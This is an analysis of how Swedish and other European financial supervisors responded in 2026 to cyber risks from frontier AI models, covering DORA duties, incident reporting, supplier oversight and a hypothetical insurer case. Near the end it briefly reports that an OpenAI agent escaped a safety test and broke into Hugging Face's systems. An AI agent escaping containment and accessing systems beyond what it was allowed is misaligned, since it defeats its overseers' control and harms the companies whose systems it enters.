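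There were good reasons to keep the request general. Firms already had binding duties under DORA, and FI can't create new ones in a news item. A separate list of measures might also have left firms unsure whether to follow the list, the regulation or the NCSC. FI and the Riksbank referred firms to the NCSC, leaving the technical advice to people who follow attacks every day. They also responded on the day the ESRB published its warning, which would have been difficult if they had needed to agree on detailed requirements first.

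A single standard would also have suited few firms. A three-day deadline for installing critical patches, for example, would have been too slow for a bank's public login page if attackers need only hours, and could have been reckless for an old claims system that takes a week to test and that nobody outside the company can reach. The threat was also changing quickly. In July the concern was mainly about what the newest models could do, while in November the NCSC was warning about a free tool that connects models to existing attack programs. Any list of requirements from July might have needed revision before some firms had finished working through it.

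The main objection is that nobody can check whether a firm has complied. A board can record in its minutes that it has given the matter priority, and neither FI nor the board itself can show otherwise. This matters because, as FI noted in 2021, firms may overlook the harm to others when they set their security budgets. The firms with the least interest in protecting the wider system are also the most likely to do little in response to a general appeal.

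Small firms may instead be willing to act but unable to tell which of many possible measures to take first. A large bank has specialists who can turn a sentence about resilience into a plan, while at the insurer with 40 employees, the person who reads the statement may also look after the office computers and phones. The ESRB was especially worried about such weak links, but FI and the Riksbank offered small firms no more help than they offered the largest banks. The NCSC's two-part advice reduces this problem, but the NCSC wrote it for organisations in general, so an insurer still has to work out how to apply it.

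The arguments for a general request are convincing as reasons not to impose one technical rule on every firm. They don't explain why FI asked firms nothing at all. It could have sent out a few questions without setting any standard:

- How many days did it take to install the last five critical patches?
- Who can shut down an important service at three in the morning?
- When did the firm last restore a main system from a backup, and how long did it take?

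A small insurer could have answered these questions in an afternoon and learned from them what to look at first. FI would have learned which firms were close to their limits. It already had practice in running such a survey from its much longer AI questionnaire of 2024. Some firms would have given flattering answers, so FI would have had to check a sample of the answers. But it would still have had a baseline for judging progress when it reviewed the subject later in the year.

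## The binding rules on digital resilience behind the request

DORA already obliges financial firms to identify, manage and reduce their technology risks, and Swedish law lets FI demand evidence that they do. FI could therefore have made firms answer questions about their patches and backups. The July statement has no legal force, so FI can't punish a firm just for ignoring it, but FI can act if the firm's neglect also breaches DORA, for example because the firm never assessed the threat from AI-assisted attacks.

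The regulation has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers most of the financial sector, from banks and insurers to crypto companies. Its duties do not depend on the method of attack, so FI can apply them to frontier AI without new legislation. Firms' own use of AI also falls under the AI Act.

### The board's duties and the rules on patching

Article 5 makes a firm's board ultimately responsible for the risk from its information and communication technology (ICT). The board must approve the firm's continuity and recovery plans, set a budget for resilience and decide how much risk to accept. Its members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training. The directors of Swedish banks and insurers already had these duties when FI and the Riksbank made their request in July.

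Under Article 8, a firm must continuously identify its sources of ICT risk and assess the threats and vulnerabilities relevant to it. It must also keep an inventory of its systems and assess the risks of old ones at least once a year. Article 13 requires most firms to follow technological developments that could affect their security. A bank that had not considered frontier AI by late 2026 would struggle to show that it had met these duties.

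Article 9 of DORA requires firms to have a documented policy for patches and to record, test, assess and approve every change to their systems in a controlled way. Article 10 of a technical standard that supplements DORA, also on EUR-Lex, is more specific. Firms must scan the systems behind critical or important functions for vulnerabilities at least once a week. They must also set deadlines for installing patches, decide what happens if they can't meet a deadline, and have an emergency procedure for urgent cases.

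The standard sets no limit on how long those deadlines may be. A bank could set two days for a public login page and three weeks for an internal archive. But once the bank has written its deadlines down, FI can ask how often it missed them and who knew about it. FI can also question a deadline that looks far too long for the risk.

Articles 11 and 12 deal with recovery, which Johan Almenberg stressed in July. Firms must test their continuity and recovery plans at least yearly, and for most firms those tests must include cyberattacks and a switch to backup systems. When a firm restores data on its own systems, it must use equipment separate from the system it is restoring.

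Article 6 requires most firms to review their whole approach to ICT risk at least once a year, and after a major incident or when a supervisor's instructions call for it. FI can ask for the report on that review. It could therefore check all this without designing a new survey, for example by asking 50 firms for their latest reports and looking for mentions of AI-assisted attacks.

### Lighter duties for small firms

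Article 4 requires firms to apply the rules in proportion to their size, risks and complexity. DORA also exempts microenterprises from several duties. A microenterprise is a firm with fewer than ten employees and no more than EUR 2 million in turnover or total assets.

| Duty | Most firms | Microenterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Review of ICT risk management (Art. 6) | At least yearly | Periodically |
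| Internal audit of ICT risk management (Art. 6) | Regularly | Not required |
| Spare system capacity (Art. 12) | Must maintain it | Must assess whether they need it |
| Following new technology (Art. 13) | Continuously | Not required |
| Tests of systems behind critical functions (Art. 24 and 25) | At least yearly, by independent testers | According to risk and resources |
| Threat-led penetration tests (Art. 26) | If the authority selects the firm | Exempt |

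Article 16 sets simpler risk rules for certain other firms, including small investment firms without close links to others and pension institutions with fewer than 100 members. These rules may be only slightly less demanding, as the Dutch markets supervisor, the AFM, describes them as broadly similar to the regular ones in *Simplified ICT risk management framework*.

Insurers are not on the Article 16 list. DORA exempts some very small insurers, but an insurer with 40 employees would normally have to follow the full rules in proportion to its size. It needs a patch policy, though the policy can be much shorter than a large bank's.

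### When a firm must report an incident

Article 17 requires firms to record all ICT incidents and significant cyber threats. They must report an incident to the supervisor only if it is major. Article 18 lists what they have to consider when deciding whether it is: how many customers it affected, how long it lasted, how far it spread geographically, what data the firm lost, how critical the affected services were and how much it cost.

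Several small incidents can also count as one major incident if they have the same root cause and have occurred at least twice within six months, according to the Austrian supervisor's guidance, FMA's *DORA*. A firm that repeatedly takes down the same service with badly tested patches might therefore have to report the outages, even if each one is short.

A firm must send its first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, according to *DORA-Art.19*, a compliance guide from The Art of Service. It then has 72 hours to send an intermediate report and a further month to send the final one, which explains the root cause. If the incident affects customers' financial interests, the firm must also tell them without undue delay.

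Swedish firms report ICT incidents to FI. FI issued detailed reporting rules on 18 December 2024, a month before DORA began to apply (Finansinspektionen, 2024). Insurers already had their own incident rules, so Finansinspektionen's *Regulations amending supervisory reporting for insurance business (FFFS 2024:30)* (2024) removed ICT incidents from those rules and left them to DORA. FI passes details of major incidents to the Riksbank and the relevant European authority. Under Article 22 of DORA, it may also send the reporting firm anonymised information about similar threats elsewhere.

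Reporting a threat that has not yet caused a major incident is voluntary under Article 19. This matters for frontier AI because a bank could struggle for months with a growing queue of critical patches without having to report anything, and FI would have to ask to find out.

### Suppliers and the limits of EU oversight

Under Article 28, a firm that buys an ICT service remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. It must check the supplier's security before signing, plan how to leave the supplier if necessary, and keep a register of its ICT service contracts, which FI can request in full. Article 29 requires the firm to consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same company for other important services.

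Article 30 says the contracts must require the supplier to help during an incident, either free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand, and to cooperate with the customer's supervisor. For critical or important functions, the contract must also give the customer and the supervisor the right to inspect the supplier, and require the supplier to take part in the customer's threat-led tests. A small insurer with little bargaining power can tell a supplier that the law requires these terms.

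The largest suppliers also come under EU oversight. Under Article 31, the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) decide which ones are critical to the financial sector. According to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, an official summary of DORA, a supplier must first meet numerical thresholds, and the authorities then consider how much harm its failure could do and how heavily firms rely on it. One of the ESAs becomes the lead overseer of each critical supplier.

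The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, including to how the supplier releases patches. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. A company with yearly sales of SEK 365 billion could face penalties of up to SEK 10 million a day, or roughly SEK 1.8 billion over six months.

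The overseer can't impose that penalty on a supplier for rejecting its advice on patches. Under Article 42, the supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't, much as an EU country must answer an ESRB recommendation. If it gives no adequate explanation, the overseer publishes the supplier's name. As a last resort, FI may then order Swedish firms to stop using the service until the supplier has dealt with the risk.

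### FI's powers under Swedish law

Sweden's supplementary act, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag med kompletterande bestämmelser till EU:s förordning om digital operativ motståndskraft* (2024), makes FI responsible for supervising compliance with DORA. FI may order any person or company to provide information or documents, and summon people for questioning. It can attach a conditional fine to these orders. It may also inspect a financial firm's premises when supervision requires it.

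FI's power to demand information extends beyond financial firms. For instance, FI could ask a Swedish software supplier which version of a program it had installed for an insurer, instead of waiting for the insurer to find out. Enforcing such a demand against a company in California would be much harder.

The sanctions for a breach depend on the kind of firm. For crypto service providers and a few others, the act itself lets FI order a correction, issue a remark or warning and, for a serious breach, withdraw the firm's authorisation. The maximum fine for a company is the highest of the equivalent of EUR 1 million, 10% of yearly turnover, or three times the profit from the breach. FI can also seek a ban of three to ten years on a director who caused a serious breach deliberately or through gross negligence.

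Those provisions do not apply to banks and insurers, whose sanctions are in the laws for each sector. Svensk författningssamling (2024) links the banking law to DORA through a new section that requires a credit institution's network and information systems to comply with the regulation. Article 50 of DORA requires every country to give supervisors at least the powers to order a firm to stop a breach, to take measures, including financial ones, and to publish the name of whoever is responsible.

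After a successful attack, FI could find a firm in breach of the rules only if it showed that the firm had failed in a duty, for example by leaving a critical flaw open long after the firm's own deadline. Such a failure is easier to prove than a failure to give AI "priority", because the firm's policies, logs and inventories provide the evidence.

### Who runs threat-led penetration tests

DORA's threat-led penetration tests follow the same approach as the TIBER tests already in use in Sweden. Article 26 requires selected firms to undergo one at least every three years. FI decides which Swedish firms must take part and how often. The Riksbank supervises and coordinates the tests, can charge firms a fee for them, and certifies that a test met the requirements. FI and the Riksbank must normally consult each other before making decisions that affect the other.

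The certificate confirms only that the firm carried out the test correctly. A bank whose testers reached its payment system in two days can still get one, provided it has documented the test and agreed a plan to fix the weaknesses.

A bank that completed a test in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos, might not have to repeat it until March 2029, which is a long gap at the pace the AI Security Institute measured. FI can shorten the interval, and under the act its decision can take effect immediately. But more tests would require additional skilled testers, and every test on live systems could cause an outage.

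Article 26 also allows several firms that share a supplier to test it together. The supplier then hires an outside tester, and one of the firms directs the test. Joint testing is one of the few parts of DORA designed to examine a weakness that many firms share.

### The Riksbank's oversight and the new crisis function

EUR-Lex's list of the firms that DORA covers includes central securities depositories and central counterparties, which handle securities trades, but has no separate category for payment system operators. The Riksbank's oversight is therefore especially important for payments. The Riksbank can require information from the companies that run financial infrastructure, from their subcontractors, and from the subcontractors of banks that take part in RIX, the central payment system.

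The Riksbank's other new instrument is the crisis function that Sweden had been debating since 2024. The Riksbank's *A new function for operational crisis management in the financial sector* (2026) announced on 30 June that the function would start on 1 July, and the Riksbank confirms on its preparedness page that it did.

The law behind the group, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2022:1568) om Sveriges riksbank* (2026), makes the Riksbank its leader. The permanent members are FI, the Swedish National Debt Office, companies of particular importance for payments, and infrastructure companies that the Riksbank selects. A selected infrastructure company can appeal to a court. In May, the Riksbank was still consulting on new rules for the payment companies. The Swedish Conscription and Civil Service Agency (2026), one of the bodies it consulted, had no objections.

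The function prepares for serious disruptions in the financial system and helps its members handle them. When such a disruption occurs or seems possible, the Riksbank, FI and the Debt Office jointly assess whether to activate the function. Members must give one another the information the function needs, unless secrecy rules apply and the reasons for secrecy are stronger than the reasons for sharing. They may not disclose or exploit confidential information they receive.

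The function can't order a bank to install a patch or disconnect a server. According to the government's bill, *En ny funktion för operativ krishantering i den finansiella sektorn*, it takes over no formal powers from its members. If the same flaw stopped card payments at three banks, the members would work from the same information but still make their own decisions. One bank could tell the others which setting stopped the attack, FI could use its supervisory powers, and the Riksbank could decide whether to keep RIX open later.

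The law omits the limits FI sought on the Riksbank's right to invite firms. The Riksbank may invite anyone with useful knowledge or resources, although it has a general duty to cooperate with FI and must share the information FI needs. FI still leads the sector's wider preparedness work, so a bank may have to plan for a crisis with both authorities. The law also leaves the NCSC's role open, because it requires cooperation with the civil defence agency and "other relevant authorities" without naming the NCSC.

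### The European authorities' statement of 31 July

The European Supervisory Authorities had already endorsed the ESRB's warning, according to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*. On 31 July they explained how firms could respond under existing rules. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) calls DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation" and lists 16 example measures, grouped under prevention, detection and management.

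The table summarises them. The last column shows the most closely related rules. Most of these matches are inferred, because the ESAs cited an article for only one of the 16. "Standard" means the technical standard on ICT risk.

| Measure | What a firm could do | Related rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevention** | | |
| Automated security controls | Build scanning and patching into the development and running of systems | Standard, Art. 10 |
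| Security by design | Divide networks into separate parts and study how attackers might target critical systems | Art. 9 |
| Protection of source code | Keep its own code and critical settings confidential | Art. 9 |
| Smaller attack surface | Remove unnecessary connections and retire old systems | Art. 8 and 9 |
| Faster patching | Automate patches for high-risk systems first, then extend this to other systems, including backups | Art. 9; Standard, Art. 10 |
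| Stricter access | Require a second proof of identity and give staff only the access they need | Art. 9 |
| Supply chain checks | Monitor the security of service providers, software and hardware makers and open-source projects | Art. 28 |
| **Detection** | | |
| Continuous scanning | Look for vulnerabilities all the time, in as much depth as the risk requires | Standard, Art. 10 |
| Logging and behavioural monitoring | Look for unusual activity and set traps for intruders, without collecting too much data | Art. 10 |
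| More frequent checks | Test and check compliance more often than once a year | Art. 24 and 25 |
| **Management** | | |
| Plans for several failures | Prepare for simultaneous failures and protect backups from the risks facing the main systems | Art. 11 and 12 |
| AI scenarios in tests | Practise withstanding AI-assisted attacks | Art. 24 and 25 |
| Map of dependencies | Find the components and suppliers whose failure would stop important services | Art. 8 and 29 |
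| Continuous board involvement | Include cybersecurity in strategic decisions and provide enough resources | Art. 5 |
| Automated risk monitoring | Alert decision-makers faster when a threat appears | Art. 10 and 17 |
| Staff awareness | Train employees to notice and report anything unusual | Art. 13 |

Nearly all of these measures build on duties that firms already had. Continuous scanning, for example, goes further than the weekly minimum in the technical standard. The ESAs wrote that the list adds no requirements and is not a complete checklist, so a firm that scans weekly doesn't break the law by ignoring the suggestion to scan continuously. But if its systems are unusually exposed, FI could argue that weekly scans no longer match the risk.

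The ESAs' advice on patching is more useful than the ESRB's. The ESAs recognised that automatic patching brings risks, and suggested that firms decide in advance which patches and systems to include, automate the tests, and make sure they can restore the old version if something goes wrong. They did not say how many extra outages a supervisor should tolerate.

The ESAs also repeated the ESRB's request that supervisors make sure boards act. Boards should review their risk limits, taking into account both their firms' use of frontier AI and attackers' use of it against them. For Swedish firms, the statement fills some of the gaps that FI and the Riksbank left in July, but an insurer with 40 employees, for example, still has to choose among 16 measures.

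The authorities had also asked critical suppliers about frontier AI and planned to examine their preparedness in 2027. This approach is sensible but slow, given that the ESRB reassesses the risk every quarter.

### A shared flaw at a mid-sized insurer

A hypothetical insurer with 300 employees has a claims portal where customers upload medical certificates. The portal reads the files with a free open-source component that several banks and other insurers also use. One Monday, the volunteers who maintain the component publish a patch for a critical flaw.

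| Time | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | The patch comes out, and the insurer finds the component in its portal | Record the flaw, rank its urgency and ask suppliers whether they are affected |
| Monday 10:00 | An attacker uses the flaw to copy certificates, but nobody notices | Have systems that detect unusual activity promptly |
| Monday 11:00 | The insurer closes the portal and starts testing the patch | Follow the emergency procedure and test the change |
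| Tuesday 10:00 | The insurer installs the patch and discovers the theft in its logs | Assess the incident against the criteria in Article 18 |
| Tuesday 13:00 | The insurer classifies the incident as major | Send FI a first notification by 17:00 |
| Friday 17:00 | The latest time for the intermediate report, if the insurer sent its notification at 17:00 on Tuesday | Update FI on the incident and the response |
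| Within another month | The investigation ends | Send the final report, including the root cause |

The insurer didn't have to report the flaw on Monday morning, because a flaw is not an incident, though it could have warned FI voluntarily. By Tuesday afternoon it has to write its first notification while it is still finding out what the attacker took. Because the attacker copied medical data, the insurer must also consider its separate duties under data protection law. It must tell its board about the incident and its effects, and review its ICT risk management afterwards.

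FI would probably find little to punish. The insurer knew where it used the component, closed the portal within three hours and installed a tested patch the next day. Its weak point was detecting the theft, which took 24 hours. FI might ask why it took that long and whether the insurer could have closed the portal sooner.

On Wednesday the supplier that pays the insurer's pensions replies that it also uses the flawed component and needs another week to install the patch. The insurer can demand the help its contract promises and, if it has prepared an alternative, make pension payments another way. It can't install the patch on the supplier's system. Since the financial system is still working, the authorities have no obvious reason to activate the crisis function, and the insurer is probably not a permanent member anyway.

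### Where the rules fit poorly

The first difficulty in this case is patching, because Article 9 requires firms to test changes and testing took the insurer 23 hours. DORA leaves room for an emergency procedure with fewer tests, but a firm might have to report an outage from a hurried patch as a major incident, so the patching dilemma that the ESRB left open remains. FI could reduce the problem by telling firms what evidence it would accept for an emergency decision, such as a short record of the threat, the skipped tests and the plan for reversing the patch.

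The supplier register would not have helped the insurer find the flaw. It lists contracts for ICT services, and the insurer has no contract with the volunteers who maintain a free component. The technical standard partly fills this gap by requiring firms to track the open-source components used in services that support critical or important functions. But that information stays within each firm, so even if FI collected every register in Sweden, it would not see that 30 firms use the same component.

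The register also doesn't reliably show what suppliers use in their own systems. The insurer learned of the second copy of the component only by asking, two days after the patch came out. The Riksbank can ask some subcontractors in the payments sector directly. To question an insurer's suppliers, FI would have to use its general power to demand information, and it would first need to know whom to ask.

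Even with a complete map, FI could not repair the component. It can require each of the 30 firms to install the patch, but it has no authority over how quickly the maintainers write one. EU oversight doesn't cover the maintainers either, because it applies only to suppliers that the ESAs have designated as critical. If 30 firms each asked the same few volunteers for help, they might slow the repair down. The firms would do better to send one engineer each, but DORA doesn't require them to. Article 45 lets them voluntarily exchange information about threats within trusted groups.

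If the flaw is with a designated supplier, the authorities have more influence but act slowly. After an inspection, the overseer has up to three months to adopt its recommendations, the supplier has 60 days to reply, and FI must then warn the financial firms before it can order them to stop using the service. This can take about seven months in total. An order to stop could also cause the disruption it is meant to prevent, since a bank can't quickly move its payment system to another cloud provider, and many other banks might be trying to move at the same time.

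## How other European authorities responded to the same risk, June to October 2026

European authorities gave financial firms similar advice about frontier AI in 2026 but differed in what they asked firms to do in response. The ECB asked every large bank it supervises for a written action plan by 31 October. The Dutch, Danish and British authorities published advice or questions and, like FI and the Riksbank, set no deadline. Several authorities had acted before the ESRB published its warning, so the warning explains only part of this activity.

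### Dutch advice for smaller firms

In June the Dutch markets supervisor published a short analysis, the AFM's *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions* (2026). The AFM was most concerned about small and medium-sized firms, because their security is often less developed and some still run old systems. It told firms not to "adopt a wait-and-see approach" and recommended four steps:

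- Install critical security updates as quickly as possible, preferably automatically.
- Watch systems for anything unusual, keep reliable backups and limit the damage during an incident, for example by separating systems.
- Try using AI to find and rank weaknesses, in a controlled way and together with suppliers where possible.
- Keep up basic measures, such as a second proof of identity at login and careful control of access rights.

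The AFM added that firms did not need advanced tools straight away, since even basic logging, perhaps through their IT supplier, would help. An insurer with 40 employees could act on this advice more easily than on a request to prioritise the risk.

The AFM's advice on updates was less careful, because it did not mention that a faulty update can take a service down. A small firm that installs every update automatically may have nobody who can reverse a faulty one. The AFM referred firms to DORA's technical standard for details on patching. It expected them to work out what else they needed, but did not ask for a plan or a reply.

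### The ECB's letter of 7 July

Claudia Buch (2026), chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, asked for much more in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to the chief executives of the banks the ECB directly supervises. There are about 110 of these banks, according to Colliander (2026) in *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit*. Each bank had to assess how the new threats affected it and draw up a plan with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and timelines. The plan had to cover six areas, and the ECB listed specific actions for banks to consider in each.

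| Area | Time frame | Examples of the ECB's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed systems | Short term | List all software, including open-source components, and reduce what outsiders can reach from the internet |
| Patching | Short term | Prepare for larger and more frequent batches of patches, and write faster repairs into supplier contracts |
| Monitoring | Short term | Improve the monitoring of logs and network traffic to detect intrusions |
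| Governance and suppliers | Short term | Check whether budgets and staff are sufficient, and find out how prepared suppliers are |
| Layered defence | Longer term | Divide networks into separate parts, and replace old systems or protect them with extra controls |
| Response and recovery | Longer term | Practise for very fast attacks and for the loss of a cloud service, and share information with other banks |

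Buch also told banks to promptly address weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections, reviews and a 2024 cyber resilience stress test. This may be the most useful demand in the letter, because each bank has its own list of unresolved findings and the ECB can check whether the bank is resolving them.

The ESRB had not said clearly whether the danger was temporary. Buch called it a "long-term shift in the threat landscape", which gives a board reason to raise its security budget permanently. She was no clearer than the ESRB on the patching dilemma, and asked only for quick repairs that also kept operations stable.

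The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, called the letter a "material escalation" of what supervisors expected. The legal duties were still those in DORA, but each plan went to a Joint Supervisory Team, which includes both EU and national supervisors (MLex, *Big banks should submit AI cybersecurity action plan by Oct. 31*, 2026). That team supervises the bank all year, so it can later question a bank that has not carried out its plan.

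The ECB postponed its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up staff, and offered to consider changing other supervisory work case by case. The bank lobby group AFME asked it to go further by cancelling the questionnaire and delaying on-site inspections and threat-led penetration tests, because all of these "compete directly for specialist time and attention". This argument is reasonable for the questionnaire, which mostly records what a bank already knows, but much weaker for penetration tests, because postponing one may leave a serious weakness undiscovered until an attacker exploits it.

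### What the ECB has said since the deadline

On 20 November, three weeks after the action plans were due, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported the results of the ECB's latest yearly review of the banks it supervises. The ECB found cyber and ICT deficiencies at 92% of them, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores. These results probably came too early to reflect the action plans, but they suggest that close supervision and almost two years of DORA had not been enough to remove ordinary weaknesses.

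On 7 December, Buch discussed the banks' action plans again in a Paris speech, the ECB's *The future of money and finance in Europe* (2026). According to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*, she said the ECB was still reviewing the plans and would share its findings and good practices with the industry. In July she had promised the conclusions only to the banks that the ECB supervises. If the ECB publishes its findings, a Stockholm bank that took no part in the review could compare its preparations with those of about 110 other banks.

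### Denmark's seven expectations

Denmark is the closest comparison with Sweden, because it also belongs to the EU but not to the banking union. On 21 August its supervisor, Finanstilsynet, warned directly for the first time that AI could worsen the cyber threat to finance, according to *Truslen fra AI stiger* (Vestergaard, 2026). Finanstilsynet said AI was developing so fast that preparations made before the summer holidays might already need to be reviewed.

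Vestergaard describes a hypothetical attack that changes the record of how many shares people own, so that nobody knows which securities belong to whom. Such an attack neither stops a service nor steals data, and restoring quickly from a backup may make the damage worse if the backup contains the same false records. A firm would need old copies it could trust and a way to compare them with the current register.

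Finanstilsynet set out seven expectations. Global Relay's *How can Nordics firms stay ahead of frontier AI risk?* (2026), an article by a company that sells compliance software, groups them under four headings:

- **Visibility:** Firms should map where they use AI, including frontier models, and what risks this creates.
- **Ownership:** Boards and senior managers should have clear responsibility for AI risk.
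- **Vigilance:** Firms should monitor vulnerabilities and install patches at a pace that matches faster attackers.
- **Preparedness:** Plans for handling incidents and recovering from them should cover AI-driven attacks, and firms should test those plans.

Finanstilsynet also told firms to obtain enough cybersecurity expertise, in-house or from outside, and to share what they learn with one another. It accepted that no single solution would suit every firm and tied its expectations to its supervision under DORA.

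The Danish list came more than six weeks after the joint statement by FI and the Riksbank, but it covered points that the Swedish authorities had left open. It dealt with firms' own use of AI as well as outside attacks, and it gave boards a role. It had no deadline and did not require firms to submit anything. However, Finanstilsynet planned to spend part of the second half of 2026 analysing the sector's use of AI and the resulting risks, so firms had reason to expect questions.

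### Finland and Norway

Finland's supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, whose Swedish name is also Finansinspektionen, issued guidance on firms' own use of AI, which was not a reply to the ESRB. *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistyy nopeasti finanssisektorilla* (2026) reports that 93% of the firms that answered Finanssivalvonta's survey used AI or planned to within two years. The supervisor stressed careful risk management, clear responsibilities and the need to prevent discrimination. Finland had less need for a separate reply on its largest banks because it belongs to the banking union and the ECB had written directly to those banks.

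Norway, which is outside the EU but attends the ESRB's General Board without a vote, responded much as Sweden did. Its supervisor, Finanstilsynet (2026), which shares its name with Denmark's, told firms to follow the threat closely and keep control of their own and outsourced systems. Finanstilsynet and the central bank, Norges Bank, would check firms' preparedness in their ordinary supervision. The Norwegian authorities set no deadline either.

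### The British review of firms that already use frontier AI

In September the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of what firms had learned from using, testing and preparing for frontier AI models with cyber capabilities. It summarised what the firms said, mainly to help small and medium-sized firms learn from them. The FCA did not say how many firms took part, publish any measurements or report testing the firms' claims. Firms that already use these models are probably better equipped than most, so the review may make the sector look more prepared than it is.

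The review is still useful because the ESRB had described the patching problem without evidence from banks. Firms told the FCA that they could now find weaknesses faster than they could deal with them. Specialists rejected a substantial share of the models' findings, but enough real flaws remained to put considerable pressure on the people who repair systems, test patches and approve changes. To use invented figures again, if a model reported 1,000 possible flaws and specialists dismissed 800, the bank would still have 200 to fix and would have spent its specialists' time ruling out the rest.

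Firms also found that the usual severity ratings were becoming less helpful, because a model can combine several minor flaws into a route through the system. Some had begun to rank repairs by how much damage the whole route could do. If three minor flaws together lead to the payment system, a bank may do better to fix one of them before a serious flaw in an isolated archive.

The FCA's most surprising finding was that firms said a model's value depended less on which model they used than on the people, tools and controls around it. This weakens, but doesn't remove, the ESRB's concern about European access to the newest models. A bank with a less capable model and enough staff to repair the flaws it finds may be safer than one with Mythos and a long backlog of repairs. But firms were judging how useful the models were for defence, not how well their own systems would withstand an attacker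 with a better model.

The FCA's review gave firms twelve questions to consider, such as where patches are likely to be delayed and whether key suppliers are preparing for more patches. Firms didn't have to send in their answers, and the FCA said the review introduced no new rules, guidance or expectations.

### The measures side by side

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Instrument | Firms covered | Deadline | Follow-up |
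|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM, Netherlands | June | Analysis with four steps | Firms it supervises, especially smaller ones | None | General monitoring |
| ECB | 7 July | Letter requesting an action plan | About 110 large banks | 31 October | Talks with each bank and a comparison of all plans |
| FI and the Riksbank, Sweden | 7 July | Joint statement | Swedish financial institutions | None | FI review reported on 29 September |
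| Finanstilsynet, Denmark | 21 August | Seven expectations | Financial firms | None | Analysis of AI use in the second half of the year |
| FCA, UK | September | Review with twelve questions | Firms in general, especially smaller ones | None | None announced |

Sweden asked the least of firms in its statement, but FI later went further. By the end of September, it had decided to examine how banks and other firms protect themselves against attacks by advanced AI models, according to Realtid's *FI granskar bankernas skydd mot AI-hotet* (2026).

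### Which banks in Sweden the ECB's demand reached

Buch addressed her letter to "the CEO of the significant institution" and named no banks, so whether a bank in Sweden received it has to be inferred from who supervises that bank. The answer differs among the five banks that the Riksbank counts as major.

If the ECB still directly supervised the Baltic subsidiaries of SEB and Swedbank in July 2026, as it did in 2020, those subsidiaries had to submit plans, but the parent banks in Stockholm did not.

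**Handelsbanken**, the third major bank with its headquarters in Stockholm, has no Baltic subsidiary through which the demand could reach it.

**Nordea**, based in Helsinki, answers to the ECB, and its Swedish branch is part of the company that had to write the plan.

**Danske Bank**, based in Copenhagen, also operates in Sweden through a branch, so the Danish expectations of 21 August are more relevant to its Swedish business.

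Nordea and Handelsbanken both serve customers in Sweden, but by October only Nordea had to give its supervisor, the ECB, a plan by a set deadline. Finansinspektionen had not asked Handelsbanken for one, though the two banks may be equally well protected.

Buch reminded banks that they remain "fully accountable" for outsourced technology and should know how prepared their suppliers are. The Baltic subsidiaries of SEB and Swedbank may therefore also have needed information from their parent banks in Stockholm. If a subsidiary runs on systems that its parent operates, it has to ask how quickly the parent can install patches and include the answer in a plan for the ECB. FI doesn't automatically receive that plan, but supervisors of cross-border banking groups meet regularly and FI could ask for the relevant parts.

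### How much the ESRB's warning caused

Many authorities were already working on the problem in the spring. In April, Verena Ross, chair of the EU's securities markets authority ESMA, said that ESMA had been contacting firms it supervises about their defences (Insurance Journal, 2026). Norway's supervisor covered the risk in a report on 4 May. In mid-May, the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the FCA said in a joint statement that frontier AI models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

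Germany's BaFin was planning targeted inspections at about the same time, according to CeFPro Connect's *AI cyber threats force regulators into rapid response mode* (2026). In Belgium, the FSMA published *Impact of 'Frontier AI systems' on cyber risk* (2026) on 15 June, telling firms to reconsider if they had thought themselves too small or obscure to be attacked. France's markets authority had announced a survey of firms before the warning came out, and the survey was due to begin in July, according to GRC Report's *AMF Warns AI Is Reshaping Cyber Risk*.

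The published warning can't have caused any of these measures. The AFM, for instance, relied on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, documents from Anthropic and advice from the Dutch cybersecurity centre.

It is harder to tell whether the ECB's letter was a response to the warning. Buch cited the warning and described her demands as "in line with" it, but the two documents came out on the same day, so the ECB must have prepared the letter beforehand. The ECB's President also chairs the ESRB, so the same discussions could have shaped both texts. An annex to the letter lists guidance from Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, which suggests that the ECB had enough material to write the letter without the ESRB.

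The warning's influence is clearest in Luxembourg. In *Evolving opportunities and risks in artificial intelligence and its adoption* (2026), the country's financial supervisor, the CSSF, asked firms to review the warning carefully and told them what it expected of their management. The three European Supervisory Authorities also built on the warning in a statement at the end of July. They said other national authorities might adopt expectations like the ECB's, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

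Denmark's expectations also came after the warning, as GRIP's *Danish firms urged to ensure cyber risk management keeps pace with AI* notes, but other events could also explain them. The public learned on 16 July that an OpenAI agent had escaped from a safety test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Colliander, the agent carried out more than 17,000 actions in one weekend. A supervisor writing in August could have drawn on that incident as well as the ESRB's argument.

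Britain is outside the ESRB, so its response is a rough test of what supervisors would have done without the warning. Its authorities still issued a joint statement in May and a review in September. The release of Mythos and the tests that followed therefore explain better than the warning why supervisors acted at all. The warning probably affected when some of them spoke and gave smaller authorities a text to cite. This is consistent with events in Sweden, where the Riksbank had made a similar request in May but the Swedish joint statement came on the day of the warning.

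### A dated plan or a general request

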